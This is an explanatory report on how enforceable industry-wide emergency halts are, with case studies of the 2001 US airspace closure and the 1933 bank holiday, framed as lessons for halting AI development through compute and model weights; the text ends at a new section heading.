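# Emergency halts: why some can be enforced at a few control points, why others cannot, and what that means for shutting down AI

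## What makes an emergency halt easy or hard to enforce?

An emergency halt is an order or agreement to stop an activity across an industry at short notice. Governments have halted air travel and banking this way, and some researchers and politicians want the power to halt artificial intelligence (AI). Some halts are obeyed far more fully than others. US authorities cleared civil aircraft from the country's skies within hours on 11 September 2001, whereas Prohibition, the slower national ban on alcohol that began in 1920, left a large illegal trade running until its repeal.

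How easy an emergency halt is to enforce depends largely on how many parties the activity passes through. A control point (or chokepoint) is a place or party through which most of an activity must pass and which can stop it. A gated bridge is a control point for traffic across a river if there is no other bridge for miles. A bridge with a camera and no gate is not a control point because it can't stop traffic, and a gate on one of forty bridges is not because drivers can use the others. An activity is diffuse when many parties carry it on and none of them can stop the others, as with cooking at home. Leakage is the share of the activity that continues despite the halt, through channels the order exempts, people who disobey, or new channels that open in response.

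Most industries have some stages concentrated in a few places and others spread among many people. Millions of people drive, and no driver can stop the rest, but a fairly small number of refineries make the fuel. A government that wanted to stop driving would do better to close refineries than to police every driver, although people could keep driving until the fuel already in tanks and depots ran out. AI also has both kinds of stage, and telling them apart requires a few terms.

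### What there is to stop in AI

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, a picture or computer code. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that computers have adjusted automatically, not from instructions that engineers wrote line by line.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with a heavy power supply and cooling. Engineers measure compute in calculations. For example, 10,000 hypothetical chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of a review by over 100 experts, lists growth in compute, better algorithms and better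 data as the drivers of AI's rapid advance. A government can count and seize chips, but it has much less control over algorithms because they are ideas. This is one reason to expect a halt on chips alone to slow progress without ending it.

Developers produce a model by training it on an enormous quantity of material, usually starting with text. The model predicts the next fragment, and the software measures the error and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce it. Repeating this takes so many calculations that it can occupy a big data centre for weeks or months.

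A compute threshold is the number of training calculations above which a rule applies. With a threshold of 10²⁵, the invented run above would fall under the rule, but a run on a tenth of the chips for the same month would not. Lawmakers like these thresholds because a developer can estimate the count before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But better algorithms can produce equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time.

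Inference means running a trained model to get outputs from it. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, so inference can happen on far smaller machines in far more places.

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

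The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model over the network, so it can cut off those users by shutting down its own servers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People who lose access to a closed model may turn to an open one, so the gap in ability between the two matters for any halt. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report that argues for releasing weights in tiers according to risk, puts that gap at only a few months.

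### Gatekeepers in law

Lawyers dealt with the problem of control points long before AI, mostly in cases of fraud. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on parties who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. He called this gatekeeper liability. He considered accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and more generally private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate.

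*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) lists Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer must be unable to deter it. The gatekeepers must have little or no incentive of their own to block it. They must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". And legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

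When an auditor's client wants to publish false accounts, the threat of prison may not deter a manager who already faces ruin, and the fee may outweigh the auditor's scruples. If the auditor refuses, the fraud stops only if the manager cannot find another firm willing to approve the accounts. The law also has to make auditors check carefully without making honest audits unaffordable. Kraakman counted the added expense of honest audits separately, as a cost to innocent third parties.

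Kraakman also distinguished three jobs a gatekeeper might do. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who are bad along some simple dimension, and a chaperone watches a client closely over a long relationship and influences what the client does. An emergency halt mostly needs bouncers, and their job is unusually easy because they refuse everyone and don't have to judge who is bad. A blanket halt can be quick largely because it removes the need for detection, which is the concern of his fourth condition. But it also stops everyone who was doing no harm, so the burden on innocent parties is as heavy as it can be from the first hour and accumulates as the halt continues.

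The theory fits AI imperfectly. Laidlaw's *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (2010) observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A company that trains a model and sells access to it would have to police its own business. A chip supplier or data-centre owner is closer to Kraakman's auditor, though it too loses sales if it refuses. Laidlaw mainly argues that Kraakman's definition is too narrow for the internet, where the same person can be both a gatekeeper and subject to one. For example, a blogger must obey the blog host's terms but also decides which readers' comments appear. Similarly, an AI company that rents data-centre space is subject to its landlord's terms and controls its own customers' access.

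Gatekeepers can also disappear. Zittrain describes newer file-sharing systems that did without the central websites a court could shut down, and he expected regulators to turn next to the people who write the software. But he also draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's point that people can rebuild the technologies they have built, so an activity that nobody can police today may gain a control point later if regulators can get one designed in.

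### Hubs and the states that control them

Kraakman's gatekeepers answer to a single legal system. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks that cross borders. These networks consist of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Some nodes, called hubs, have far more ties than the rest. Hubs can form without anyone planning them, because newcomers tend to join where many others already are, since many services gain value with each user. Well-connected nodes also gain more knowledge than others, which attracts still more partners.

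An activity with many participants is not necessarily diffuse, because what matters is the number of parties at its narrowest point. SWIFT, for example, is the system through which banks send each other payment instructions. A group of European and US banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that belonged to one New York bank. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The internet also has narrow points, though many people in the 1990s thought it too dispersed for any government to control. About 97% of intercontinental traffic runs through roughly 300 cables, and in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt and took down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

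A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To use either power, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can compel the hub to comply. In financial messaging, the United States meets both conditions only together with its allies, because SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels. Over the internet, it can require companies to hand over information, but in Farrell and Newman's account it lacks the institutions to make them cut other states off.

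Other scholars doubt that hubs last. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence Farrell and Newman argue against, expected such imbalances to shrink as gaps in the network filled in. Farrell and Newman reply that the imbalances reinforce themselves, and they support this with two case histories that they describe, modestly, as a plausibility probe. The dispute matters less for an emergency halt. Farrell and Newman allow that networks may change in the longer term, but a halt of days or weeks only requires the hub to last that long. Their theory also excludes trade in commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, where a state that wanted a halt would have no hub to close.

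### Five questions for every case

The test applied to the cases here was devised for this report. It draws on Kraakman and on Farrell and Newman, but none of them proposed it in this form, and its only justification is that it is useful.

1. How many parties must act?
2. Can they see the activity and stop it?
3. Will they obey?
4. Can people do the same thing another way?
5. Does what is already in circulation keep working?

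The number of parties matters partly because contacting each one takes time. If an official needs ten minutes on the phone to arrange a halt with one firm, five firms take under an hour, but a thousand take about a week of nonstop calls. More officials would speed this up, but they first have to know whom to call, and when an activity is diffuse, nobody has a list of everyone involved.

Seeing an activity and stopping it are separate abilities, and the law can discourage firms from looking. Zittrain describes two early online services that faced defamation suits over their users' posts. In 1991 a court ruled for CompuServe because it mistakenly believed the company could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because the company did screen its boards, and acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the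 Prodigy ruling the next year, but any firm that becomes responsible for whatever it notices has a reason to monitor less.

Whether a party obeys a halt order depends on what it stands to lose and on whether the order reaches it. A licensed firm that needs its government's goodwill every day is likely to comply, but a firm abroad, or one that expects to earn a fortune while its rivals stand idle, is less likely to.

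The question about other ways extends Kraakman's "market alternatives" to a whole industry. It covers customers who find another supplier, suppliers who move abroad, and substitutes that do most of the same job.

Circulation matters because halting production of a thing doesn't stop people from using the ones that already exist. Suppose a government halts all production of some machine, everyone obeys, and a tenth of the machines still in use wear out each year. After one year people still have 90% of them, and after five years 59%. The halt has succeeded completely if the goal was to stop production, but it is a slow way to stop use.

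### A formula for leakage

Most of these answers fit into one line of arithmetic, equally home-made:

activity remaining = 1 − s·c·(1 − d)

Here s is the share of the activity that passes through control points, c is the share of that activity that complies, and d is the share of the stopped activity that moves elsewhere. The halt first stops s·c of the activity, but s·c·d comes back by another route. The remaining activity therefore has three parts: 1 − s, which the order never reached; s·(1 − c), which it reached but which did not comply; and s·c·d, which moved.

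| Invented case | s | c | d | Never reached | Disobeyed | Moved elsewhere | Activity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow activity, early | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| Same activity, later | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 5% | 1% | 47% | 53% |
| Diffuse activity | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% | 16% | 12% | 88% |

Because the terms multiply, the halt can never remove more than the smallest of s, c and 1 − d. In the diffuse case, even if a government won perfect obedience at its control points, 80% of the activity would continue. Stiffer penalties do very little there, because most of the activity doesn't pass through anyone they could deter.

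The middle row shows the same halt as the first, with the same level of obedience, after people have had time to adjust. The share that moves grows over time because people have to find a new supplier, learn a method, raise money or build equipment. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly over the communications on which international trade relied, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. The banks that founded SWIFT in 1973 sent their first message through it in 1977. Four years is a very long time in an emergency, but where the alternative already exists and switching takes a few clicks, d can be high on the first day. A long halt also raises the reward for evading it, because customers pay more as they get desperate, and that lowers c too. Movement does not always lead to diffusion. SWIFT began as an escape from dependence on one bank's system and became a larger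 hub than the system it replaced.

The formula is only a way of keeping track. It treats the three shares as independent, but strict obedience by licensed firms may drive customers to unlicensed ones. It also counts an activity that moves as equal to the original, although the substitute may be clumsier or more dangerous. In real cases, people usually have an estimate of the total that remained but poor figures for the three shares. If the aim is to stop use, including use of existing stocks, then s has to be the share of *use* that passes through a control point, which may be zero for a machine already in someone's garage.

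### When one holdout is enough

A halt that leaves 11% of an activity running can be a success or a failure, depending on its purpose. If the harm grows with the total amount of activity, as congestion does, removing 89% of the activity removes most of the harm. But if any single party can cause the harm, the halt may have failed completely.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave this distinction its usual form in 1983, in work on public goods, which are benefits that everyone shares whether or not they helped pay for them. Economists normally assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of individual contributions, but Hirshleifer pointed to cases where it equals the smallest one. On a low-lying island where each resident maintains one stretch of dyke, for example, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to one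 of the original diagrams, writes this weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount the community gets.

If xᵢ is the restraint that party i shows, the rule describes a halt that fails if even one party carries on. The number of parties matters much more here than in the leakage formula. If each party obeys with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, then on average 99% of them obey, however many there are. But the chance that all of them obey is 95% with five parties, 37% with a hundred, and about one in 23,000 with a thousand. Real parties are not independent, since the same law and the same fears act on all of them, so the chance would fall more gradually as parties are added, though still steeply.

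The incentives differ too. Suppose 20 parties face a danger, and each would lose 2 by pausing and gain 10 if the danger were removed. If the harm is a sum, one party's pause removes a twentieth of it. That is worth only 0.5 to that party, so each is tempted to leave the pausing to others. Under the weakest-link rule, a party that expects the other 19 to pause gains a net 8 by joining them and nothing by refusing, so it pauses. If it expects even one holdout, it would lose 2 by pausing and gain nothing, so it carries on. Such a halt can therefore hold without enforcement if the parties trust one another, but it can collapse if one party credibly doubts the others, because the rest will then expect it to hold out.

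That reasoning assumes that nobody benefits from a flood. A resident who neglects the dyke is flooded along with everyone else, but a company that keeps working while its competitors pause may win the market. If the gain from being the only holdout exceeds 8 in the example, the temptation to hold out returns. The same happens if one party doesn't believe in the danger and values its removal at less than 2.

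An activity can also depend on several control points at once. If it needs a machine from one sole supplier and electricity from another, either supplier can stop it alone, so the stricter of the two determines the outcome. Economists call this the best-shot rule, under which only the largest single contribution counts. A government then needs only one supplier to act, but if the halt is voluntary, each has good reason to leave the losses to the other. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the best-shot and weakest-link rules in experiments where players moved in sequence. As theory predicted, free riding was worst under the best-shot rule and mildest under the weakest-link rule. A government can deal with the best-shot problem by ordering one named supplier to stop. The weakest-link result is harder to apply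 to a commercial race, because players in the experiments were contributing to a common good, while a firm in a race would profit from being the last one running.

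## How did air traffic control empty American skies on 11 September 2001?

Airlines compete for passengers, but none stood to gain from being the last one flying on the morning of 11 September 2001. They also already took instructions from a single agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States and runs air traffic control. Its controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Many of them work in 22 regional centres, and a Command Center at Herndon, Virginia, oversees traffic flow across the country.

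### From New York to the whole country

Hijackers flew one airliner into the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. and another at 9:03. At 9:04 the regional centre for Boston stopped all departures from its airports, an order known as a ground stop, according to an FAA chronology issued for the tenth anniversary. At 9:06 the FAA stopped flights into or through New York's airspace from New York and three neighbouring regions, and at 9:08 it extended that ban to airports nationwide. At 9:25, 21 minutes after Boston's order, it stopped all civil departures across the country, wherever they were going.

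Two airlines moved faster than that. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found that American Airlines stopped its own departures nationwide between 9:05 and 9:10, and that United followed.

A ground stop does not affect aircraft already in the air. At 9:37 a third airliner hit the Pentagon. The Command Center learned of it from news reports at 9:42, and its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, who was on his first day in the job, ordered all FAA facilities to tell every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The FAA gives the time of this order as 9:45.

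Controllers had been landing aircraft for almost an hour when the FAA published a notice at 10:39 closing all airports to take-offs and landings. At 11:06 it formally suspended operations throughout the national airspace. Dwyre (2021) recounts both steps in *Shutting Down the Sky*, drawing on FAA files in the National Archives.

### Who gave the order, and on what authority

Sliney did not ask for permission. A manager at the Command Center had asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a national ground stop, and the Command Center ordered one while the executives were still discussing it. At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), Commissioner Slade Gorton suggested to Sliney that he had lacked the authority to order either the ground stop or the landings. "I believed I had the authority to do those things on that day," Sliney replied. His job was to run the national airspace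 safely and efficiently, and he saw the national ground stop as a larger version of the regional ones already in force. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy head at the time of the attacks, agreed. He said the Command Center made decisions of that type daily, though not on that scale.

There was no such routine for ordering planes to land. Sliney said his supervisors and specialists had been looking for something more to do, and the Pentagon crash led to the order.

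The Department of Transportation first credited its secretary, Norman Mineta, with ordering all airborne traffic down at 9:25. The trade publication AIN (2007) reconstructed a different sequence, in which New York's regional centre began stopping traffic at 9:06 and the FAA's head, Jane Garvey, issued the national ground stop verbally at 9:26, after an oral order from Mineta, and in writing at 9:29. Belger's testimony may reconcile some of this, since he recalled that department officials were reaching the same conclusion at the same time. Controllers didn't need to know who had given the order before acting, because every version of it required much the same thing.

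The officials in 2001 didn't need a plan either, although one existed. In 1971 the FAA and the military had written a guide to clearing civil aircraft from the sky in a defence emergency, and the country had grounded its civil aircraft for exercises at least three times. The officials had probably never heard of the guide, according to AIN, but the procedure they improvised closely matched it.

### How fast the sky emptied

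The order went through a chain of communication that was in use every day. The Command Center told the FAA's facilities, and controllers there told the pilots on their radio frequencies. Nobody had to compile a list of who was flying. The 9/11 Commission counted about 4,500 commercial and private aircraft that landed without incident, an average of roughly 200 for each regional centre.

The FAA says the sky over the 48 contiguous states was clear of commercial and private flights at 12:15 p.m., two and a half hours after the order to land. That is an average of 30 landings a minute. But AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001) counted 460 airports with controllers, so an even spread would have given each airport about ten landings in total. The finishing time is somewhat uncertain, because field reports that AIN collected put the last landing in the continental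 United States at 2:07 p.m., more than four hours after the order, and later still in Hawaii.

Conditions that day also helped. Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World* notes that the weather was clear in the crowded northeast, that Tuesday is one of the two quietest days of the week for air travel, and that airlines had cut flights because of an economic slowdown. On a stormy Friday in July, controllers would have had more planes to land and fewer usable runways.

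### The flights that Canada took

The United States had also closed its airspace to aircraft over the oceans. About 500 flights were on their way, entering Canadian airspace at a rate of one or two a minute, according to Transport Canada, the government department responsible for aviation. The department told Nav Canada, which runs the country's air traffic control, to send back every flight with enough fuel to return. Some 270 turned around. Another 224 passenger flights, carrying more than 33,000 people, landed at 17 Canadian airports, as did 10 cargo flights. Nav Canada counted 238 landings, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Airliners as Weapons*, and the cargo flights explain most of the difference between that figure and 224.

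In Cader's *Four Days in September*, John Read, who coordinated the response, recalled that it took five minutes to sort the flights into those that would turn back and those that would land. Officials feared more hijackers were aboard, so they kept passengers on the aircraft while staff searched them and matched every bag to its owner. Many passengers stayed in their seats for 16 hours or more. Gander, a Newfoundland town of about 10,000, received 38 aircraft carrying 6,656 people.

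The FAA could close American airspace to foreign arrivals within minutes only because Canada agreed just as quickly to take them. According to the aviation magazine Wings, more than 240 aircraft over the Atlantic were too far along to turn back when the United States closed its airspace. If Canada had refused them, most would have had to land in the United States, since they could reach nowhere else. Canada also stopped its own departures at 10:00, except for military, police and humanitarian flights.

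### Why it worked

The five questions have unusually favourable answers here. Very few parties had to make a decision. Thousands of pilots had to act, but those flying airliners were already in radio contact with a controller.

Controllers could also see the aircraft on their screens, because every aircraft above 10,000 feet had to carry a transponder, a device that sends an identifying signal. To enter the high airspace where airliners cruise, a pilot needs a controller's clearance and a working radio. A controller who withholds clearance can keep a law-abiding pilot on the ground indefinitely.

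Controllers cannot physically force a pilot to land, though, and the hijackers exploited this. They switched off the transponders on three of the four aircraft. Without a transponder signal, a controller can find an aircraft only by its raw radar echo, which shows neither its identity nor its altitude. Controllers at the regional centres did not usually display these echoes. The 9/11 Commission found that American Airlines Flight 77 flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without anyone at the FAA noticing. United Airlines Flight 93 was still under the hijackers' control when Sliney gave his order, and it crashed at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. The halt therefore could not stop the hijackers who had made it necessary, but it kept any others from taking off and removed the ordinary traffic among which a hijacked aircraft could hide.

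Nearly everyone else had good reason to obey. Pilots follow controllers' instructions on every flight and can lose their licences if they don't, and few of them probably wanted to stay in the air that morning. Once Canada had closed its airspace, they also had no other airspace to use. Passengers could still drive or take a train, but that did not undermine the halt, because its purpose was to stop aircraft from being used as weapons.

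The flights would also have ended without an order. An airliner carries only enough fuel for several hours, so every aircraft in the air at 9:45 would have landed by that night. Sliney's order brought them down sooner and stopped them from continuing to their planned destinations.

On the morning of 11 January 2023, the FAA stopped domestic departures nationwide for about an hour and a half because the computer system that distributes safety notices to pilots had failed. Unlike in 2001, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their destinations. The danger was in taking off without the latest notices, so ordering those flights to land early would have added risk and disruption for no benefit.

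Military, police and medical flights were exempt from the 2001 halt. The Command Center gave each one its own transponder code and recorded its purpose, its route, and the names and social security numbers of everyone on board, according to AIN (2007). These flights were technically leakage, but controllers could identify each of them.

### Pilots who fly by sight

The usual figure of 4,500 aircraft is the FAA's count of flights on instrument flight plans, which are the ones controllers guide. Garvey gave Congress a somewhat higher number, 4,873, but it also covered only instrument flights, and she offered no estimate for aircraft flying by sight. Because the totals exclude those aircraft, which controllers were least able to see, nobody can say what share of all flying stopped by 12:15.

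Many small private aircraft fly under visual flight rules, which means the pilot navigates by landmarks and avoids other aircraft by looking out of the window. In some low airspace, controllers have no authority over these flights. Besides the 460 airports with controllers, the country had more than 15,000 without a control tower, and a pilot who took off from one of those that morning might never have spoken to a controller. Such pilots had to learn of the halt from the written notice or the news.

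Violations of restricted airspace after the attacks give some idea of how effective written notices are. The FAA closed many more areas to unauthorised aircraft and widened the closed zone around the president from a radius of 3 nautical miles to 30, which multiplied its area by a hundred. *Homeland Security* (D'Agostino, 2005), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports about 3,400 violations between 12 September 2001 and 31 December 2004. General aviation, roughly all civil flying other than the airlines, accounted for about 88% of them.

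That is nearly three violations a day, with general aviation responsible for about 3,000 in total. None of these figures measures how many pilots defied the grounding, because the count begins the day after the attacks and covers more than three years in which most flying was legal. The 88% isn't a violation rate either, because it doesn't account for how many flights of each kind passed near a closed area.

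The total is also uncertain because the FAA and the military command that defends North American airspace defined violations differently. For most of 2004, one of the command's regional sectors logged 2,069 cases of aircraft it had monitored for airspace violations and other activities, while the command's headquarters had information on only 266.

Pilots violated the restrictions because they strayed into closed areas to avoid bad weather, took off before the FAA announced a new restriction, or did not read the notices. AVweb's *…While Pilots Continue To Violate TFRs*, also citing the GAO, adds that no violation had turned out to be related to terrorism, and that the zone around Washington alone accounted for over 1,000. The FAA stopped sending warning letters and began suspending licences for 30 to 90 days for a first accidental violation, with permanent loss for a deliberate one. Unsurprisingly,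 violations continued, since a penalty can make pilots check more carefully but does little about a zone that appears while they are already in the air.

Even so, the violations were more concentrated than the flying. D'Agostino found that aircraft from 29 airports, 17 of them in Maryland and Virginia, accounted for about 30% of all violations in the country. The FAA's own security manager could have used that pattern to decide which pilots to warn, but the department that kept the database refused him access until May 2005, saying it had to protect information about pilots.

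### Who flew again, and when

Reopening took far longer than closing. Airports had to show that they met new security rules before flights could use them. The first list, on 13 September, had 52 airports and grew to at least 200 within three hours, according to AIN's day-by-day log. Mineta announced that private aircraft could return with the airlines at 11 a.m. that day, but withdrew the permission at about that hour because the FBI and CIA objected. Most of the later dates in this table come from an FAA chronology quoted on the website 911plus. The date for Reagan National, the airport closest to central Washington, comes from Moore County Airport's history page, *This Week in Aviation History*.

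| Kind of flying | Allowed again | Time on the ground | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 13 September, 11 a.m. | 2 days | AIN |
| Private aircraft on instruments, away from New York and Washington | 14 September, 4 p.m. | 3 days | 911plus |
| Private aircraft flying by sight, away from major airports | Late on 19 September | 8 days | 911plus |
| Some flight training and sightseeing by sight | 22 September, 7 a.m. | 11 days | 911plus |
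| Flights at Reagan National | 4 October | 23 days | Moore County Airport |

Crop dusters had a stranger time. The FAA let them fly again on 14 September and grounded them immediately two days later.

Flights broadly returned in order of how well controllers could watch them. Airliners, which controllers could see and talk to throughout, came back first. Pilots who flew by sight waited four times as long, although a small aircraft does far less damage in a crash than an airliner full of fuel. Four years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2005), Congress was still pressing for looser restrictions on private aircraft at Reagan National, while the administration wanted to make the airspace limits around the capital permanent.

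## How did the 1933 bank closure work, and what escaped it?

On 6 March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed all the commercial banks in the United States. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) counts 16,790 of them in business on that date, almost four times the number of aircraft that controllers landed on 11 September 2001. Roosevelt could close them all because a bank can't do much business without other banks.

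### How banks pay each other

A deposit is a bank's promise to pay. If a customer of Bank A writes a $100 cheque to a shopkeeper who uses Bank B, Bank B has to collect $100 from Bank A. In 1933 the banks of a large city did this at a clearing house, where they exchanged cheques and paid only the differences. If A's customers had written cheques for $900,000 to B's customers, and B's had written cheques for $700,000 to A's, then A owed B $200,000. A could pay by asking the regional Federal Reserve Bank to move that sum from A's account to B's.

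The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, had twelve of these regional Reserve Banks. They also supplied banks with paper currency when customers wanted cash. Many smaller banks did not belong to the system and instead kept balances with bigger banks, often in New York, and made payments through them.

If the Reserve Banks and clearing houses close, a bank that stays open can pay out only the notes in its own vault. It can't collect on the cheques its customers deposit or get more notes when the vault runs low. Clearing houses operated in just over 250 cities, so closing a few hundred institutions could keep some 17,000 banks from doing ordinary business.

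### Closing the banks one state at a time

The closures began in Detroit. Francis Awalt, then acting head of the office that supervised nationally chartered banks, described the events there in a memoir, *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969). The Union Guardian Trust Company needed a federal loan, and the plan required Henry Ford to let $7.5 million of his company's deposits be repaid only after that loan. Ford refused on 13 February and threatened to withdraw about $25 million from another large Detroit bank the next morning. The governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state on 14 February to keep the trust company from failing.

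Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that Michigan's closure confirmed depositors' fears and started a nationwide rush for cash. People in other states had good reason to withdraw their money before their own governors closed the banks too. Between 8 February and 8 March, currency held by the public rose by about a third, from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also traces the other states' closures to Michigan's, but adds that fear of a devaluation was causing a run on the dollar at home and abroad.

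By the evening of 4 March, the Associated Press listed banks as closed in 28 states, partly or mostly closed in 10, and limiting withdrawals in 11, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Some states were hard to classify. Indiana's governor announced that he would not close the banks, but a new state law let them limit withdrawals to 0.1 per cent, or $1 from a $1,000 deposit. At least two banks in New York City ignored the governor's closure and stayed open.

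The Reserve Banks were in trouble too. The law required them to hold gold worth 40% of the notes they issued, and by 3 March the New York Reserve Bank's ratio had fallen to 24%. Its head, George Harrison, had opposed closing the banks in New York State alone. According to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, he pointed out that his bank would still have to pay gold to foreigners, and that banks elsewhere in the country couldn't function without New York's. The city's leading bankers had said they "would rather stay open and take their beating". By 3 March the New York Reserve Bank's directors were asking for a national closure, and Harrison had dropped his opposition to a statewide one. The city's big banks then endorsed the statewide closure, on condition that the record showed they hadn't asked for it.

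On his last full day in office, President Herbert Hoover would not order a national closure unless Roosevelt publicly endorsed it, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2023). On 4 March all twelve Reserve Banks stayed closed. A nationwide closure probably became unavoidable then, two days before anyone ordered one.

### The proclamation and its legal basis

Roosevelt issued his proclamation at 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, 36 hours after he took the oath of office. Treasury and Federal Reserve officials had written the original drafts for Hoover. The proclamation forbade banks to pay out deposits, make loans, deal in foreign exchange or "transact any other banking business whatsoever". In earlier panics, such as the one in 1907, banks had refused to turn deposits into cash, but Silber notes that the entire payments system had never stopped before.

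Roosevelt's authority to close the banks was doubtful because he relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress had passed for use in war. *Roosevelt's Recession*, an article in a student journal, points out that the act didn't limit emergency powers to wartime, and calls his use of it a controversial precedent.

The legal doubt had little time to matter, because Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March and its first title approved the proclamation after the fact. A bank that wanted to challenge the closure in court would have had three days, with the Reserve Banks shut and most banks already closed or restricted by their states. Silber and Jabaily describe no bank that stayed open in defiance of the national order.

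The rest of the act dealt with reopening the banks. It let federal officials take control of weak banks and put government capital into others. Most importantly for Silber's argument, it allowed the Reserve Banks to issue emergency currency, without gold backing, against a bank's ordinary assets, such as loans.

### Reopening by licence

A bank could reopen only with a licence. Banks in the twelve Reserve Bank cities began reopening on 13 March, banks in other cities with clearing houses on 14 March, and the rest from 15 March. Regulators had little time to decide which banks to license. Awalt, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, did not ask his chief examiners to start sorting banks until 8 March, and they used old examination reports. He first estimated that only about 2,500 national banks had enough cash to reopen, then raised this to 5,300 once the Emergency Banking Act made emergency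 currency available.

Jaremski and colleagues matched internal Federal Reserve records with a commercial bank directory to find out what happened to each bank.

| Position at the end of March 1933 | Banks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reopened | 11,793 | 70% |
| Open, but with limits on business such as withdrawals | 1,685 | 10% |
| Neither | 3,312 | 20% |

Nearly 85% of the banks in the top row reopened within the first week. States handled restricted reopenings. Massachusetts, for example, at first limited withdrawals to $10, for food, fuel and medicine.

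The number of banks that never reopened is less certain. Jabaily puts it at about 4,000. Silber cites a count of 4,215 banks still closed on 12 April, holding nearly $4 billion in deposits, but some reopened later. Jaremski and colleagues find that another 1,500 banks received full licences by the end of June. They conclude that just under 4,000 either closed permanently or needed substantial new capital before reopening, so fewer than 4,000 never reopened.

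### Why depositors came back

The government had enforced the national closure by 6 March, but enforcement alone could not end the panic. Michigan had enforced its closure too, and the panic spread. In March, however, depositors had reason to think the reopened banks would be safe.

Roosevelt told them so in a radio address on 12 March. Silber argues that the speech worked because the Emergency Banking Act supported it. If the Reserve Banks would supply any licensed bank with as much currency as its customers demanded, every deposit in a reopened bank was in effect fully insured. The Reserve Banks worried about losses on such lending, so on 11 March Roosevelt sent word that he would ask Congress to cover them. Silber shows that the *New York Times* was already reporting the guarantee as a moral one, though he concedes that most Americans didn't read it.

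His best evidence is that the public quickly returned much of the cash it had withdrawn. People took out $1.78 billion in the four weeks to 8 March and returned $1.18 billion, or two-thirds, by the end of the month. The calm was partly compulsory, since Treasury rules told banks to refuse withdrawals that they thought were for hoarding, but no rule forced people to deposit paper money.

Silber's other evidence comes from the stock market, which closed during the bank holiday and rose by 15.34% on the day it reopened, 15 March. To test whether this was unusual, he converted it to a continuously compounded return of 14.27% and compared it with normal daily variation of 2.48%. Eight trading days had passed since the last session, so he scaled the variation by the square root of eight:

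14.27 / (2.48 × √8) ≈ 2.03

That is just over the conventional cutoff of about 2, but the test can't show which event moved prices. Between the two sessions, Roosevelt had also begun pushing a bill to cut federal spending by $500 million, and the *Chicago Tribune* gave the bill some of the credit.

Silber is responding to the economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore, who think the bank holiday mattered little. They credit the recovery to Roosevelt's later commitment to inflation and a cheaper dollar. Wigmore also argued that the reviews of the banks were too hasty to create much confidence. Their explanation fits the rise in share prices up to July better than the return of cash to the banks in March, because a devaluation would have hurt deposits just as much as the notes people were exchanging for them.

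Jaremski and colleagues confirm part of Wigmore's complaint. Banks with more cash and capital were more likely to reopen in March, but a statistical model that included these and many other factors classified only 77% of the decisions correctly, compared with 69% for guessing that every bank reopened. Jesse Jones, who ran the federal agency that invested in banks, later admitted that many unsound banks had resumed business.

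Roosevelt had assured listeners that a bank opening later was as good as one opening first, but depositors did not believe him. Banks that reopened quickly gained more deposits than comparable or stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. Jaremski and colleagues find that the stigma of late reopening lasted a decade, but they find no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered. Every bank in their data had closed, so the study cannot show what would have happened without a closure.

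### Money outside the banks

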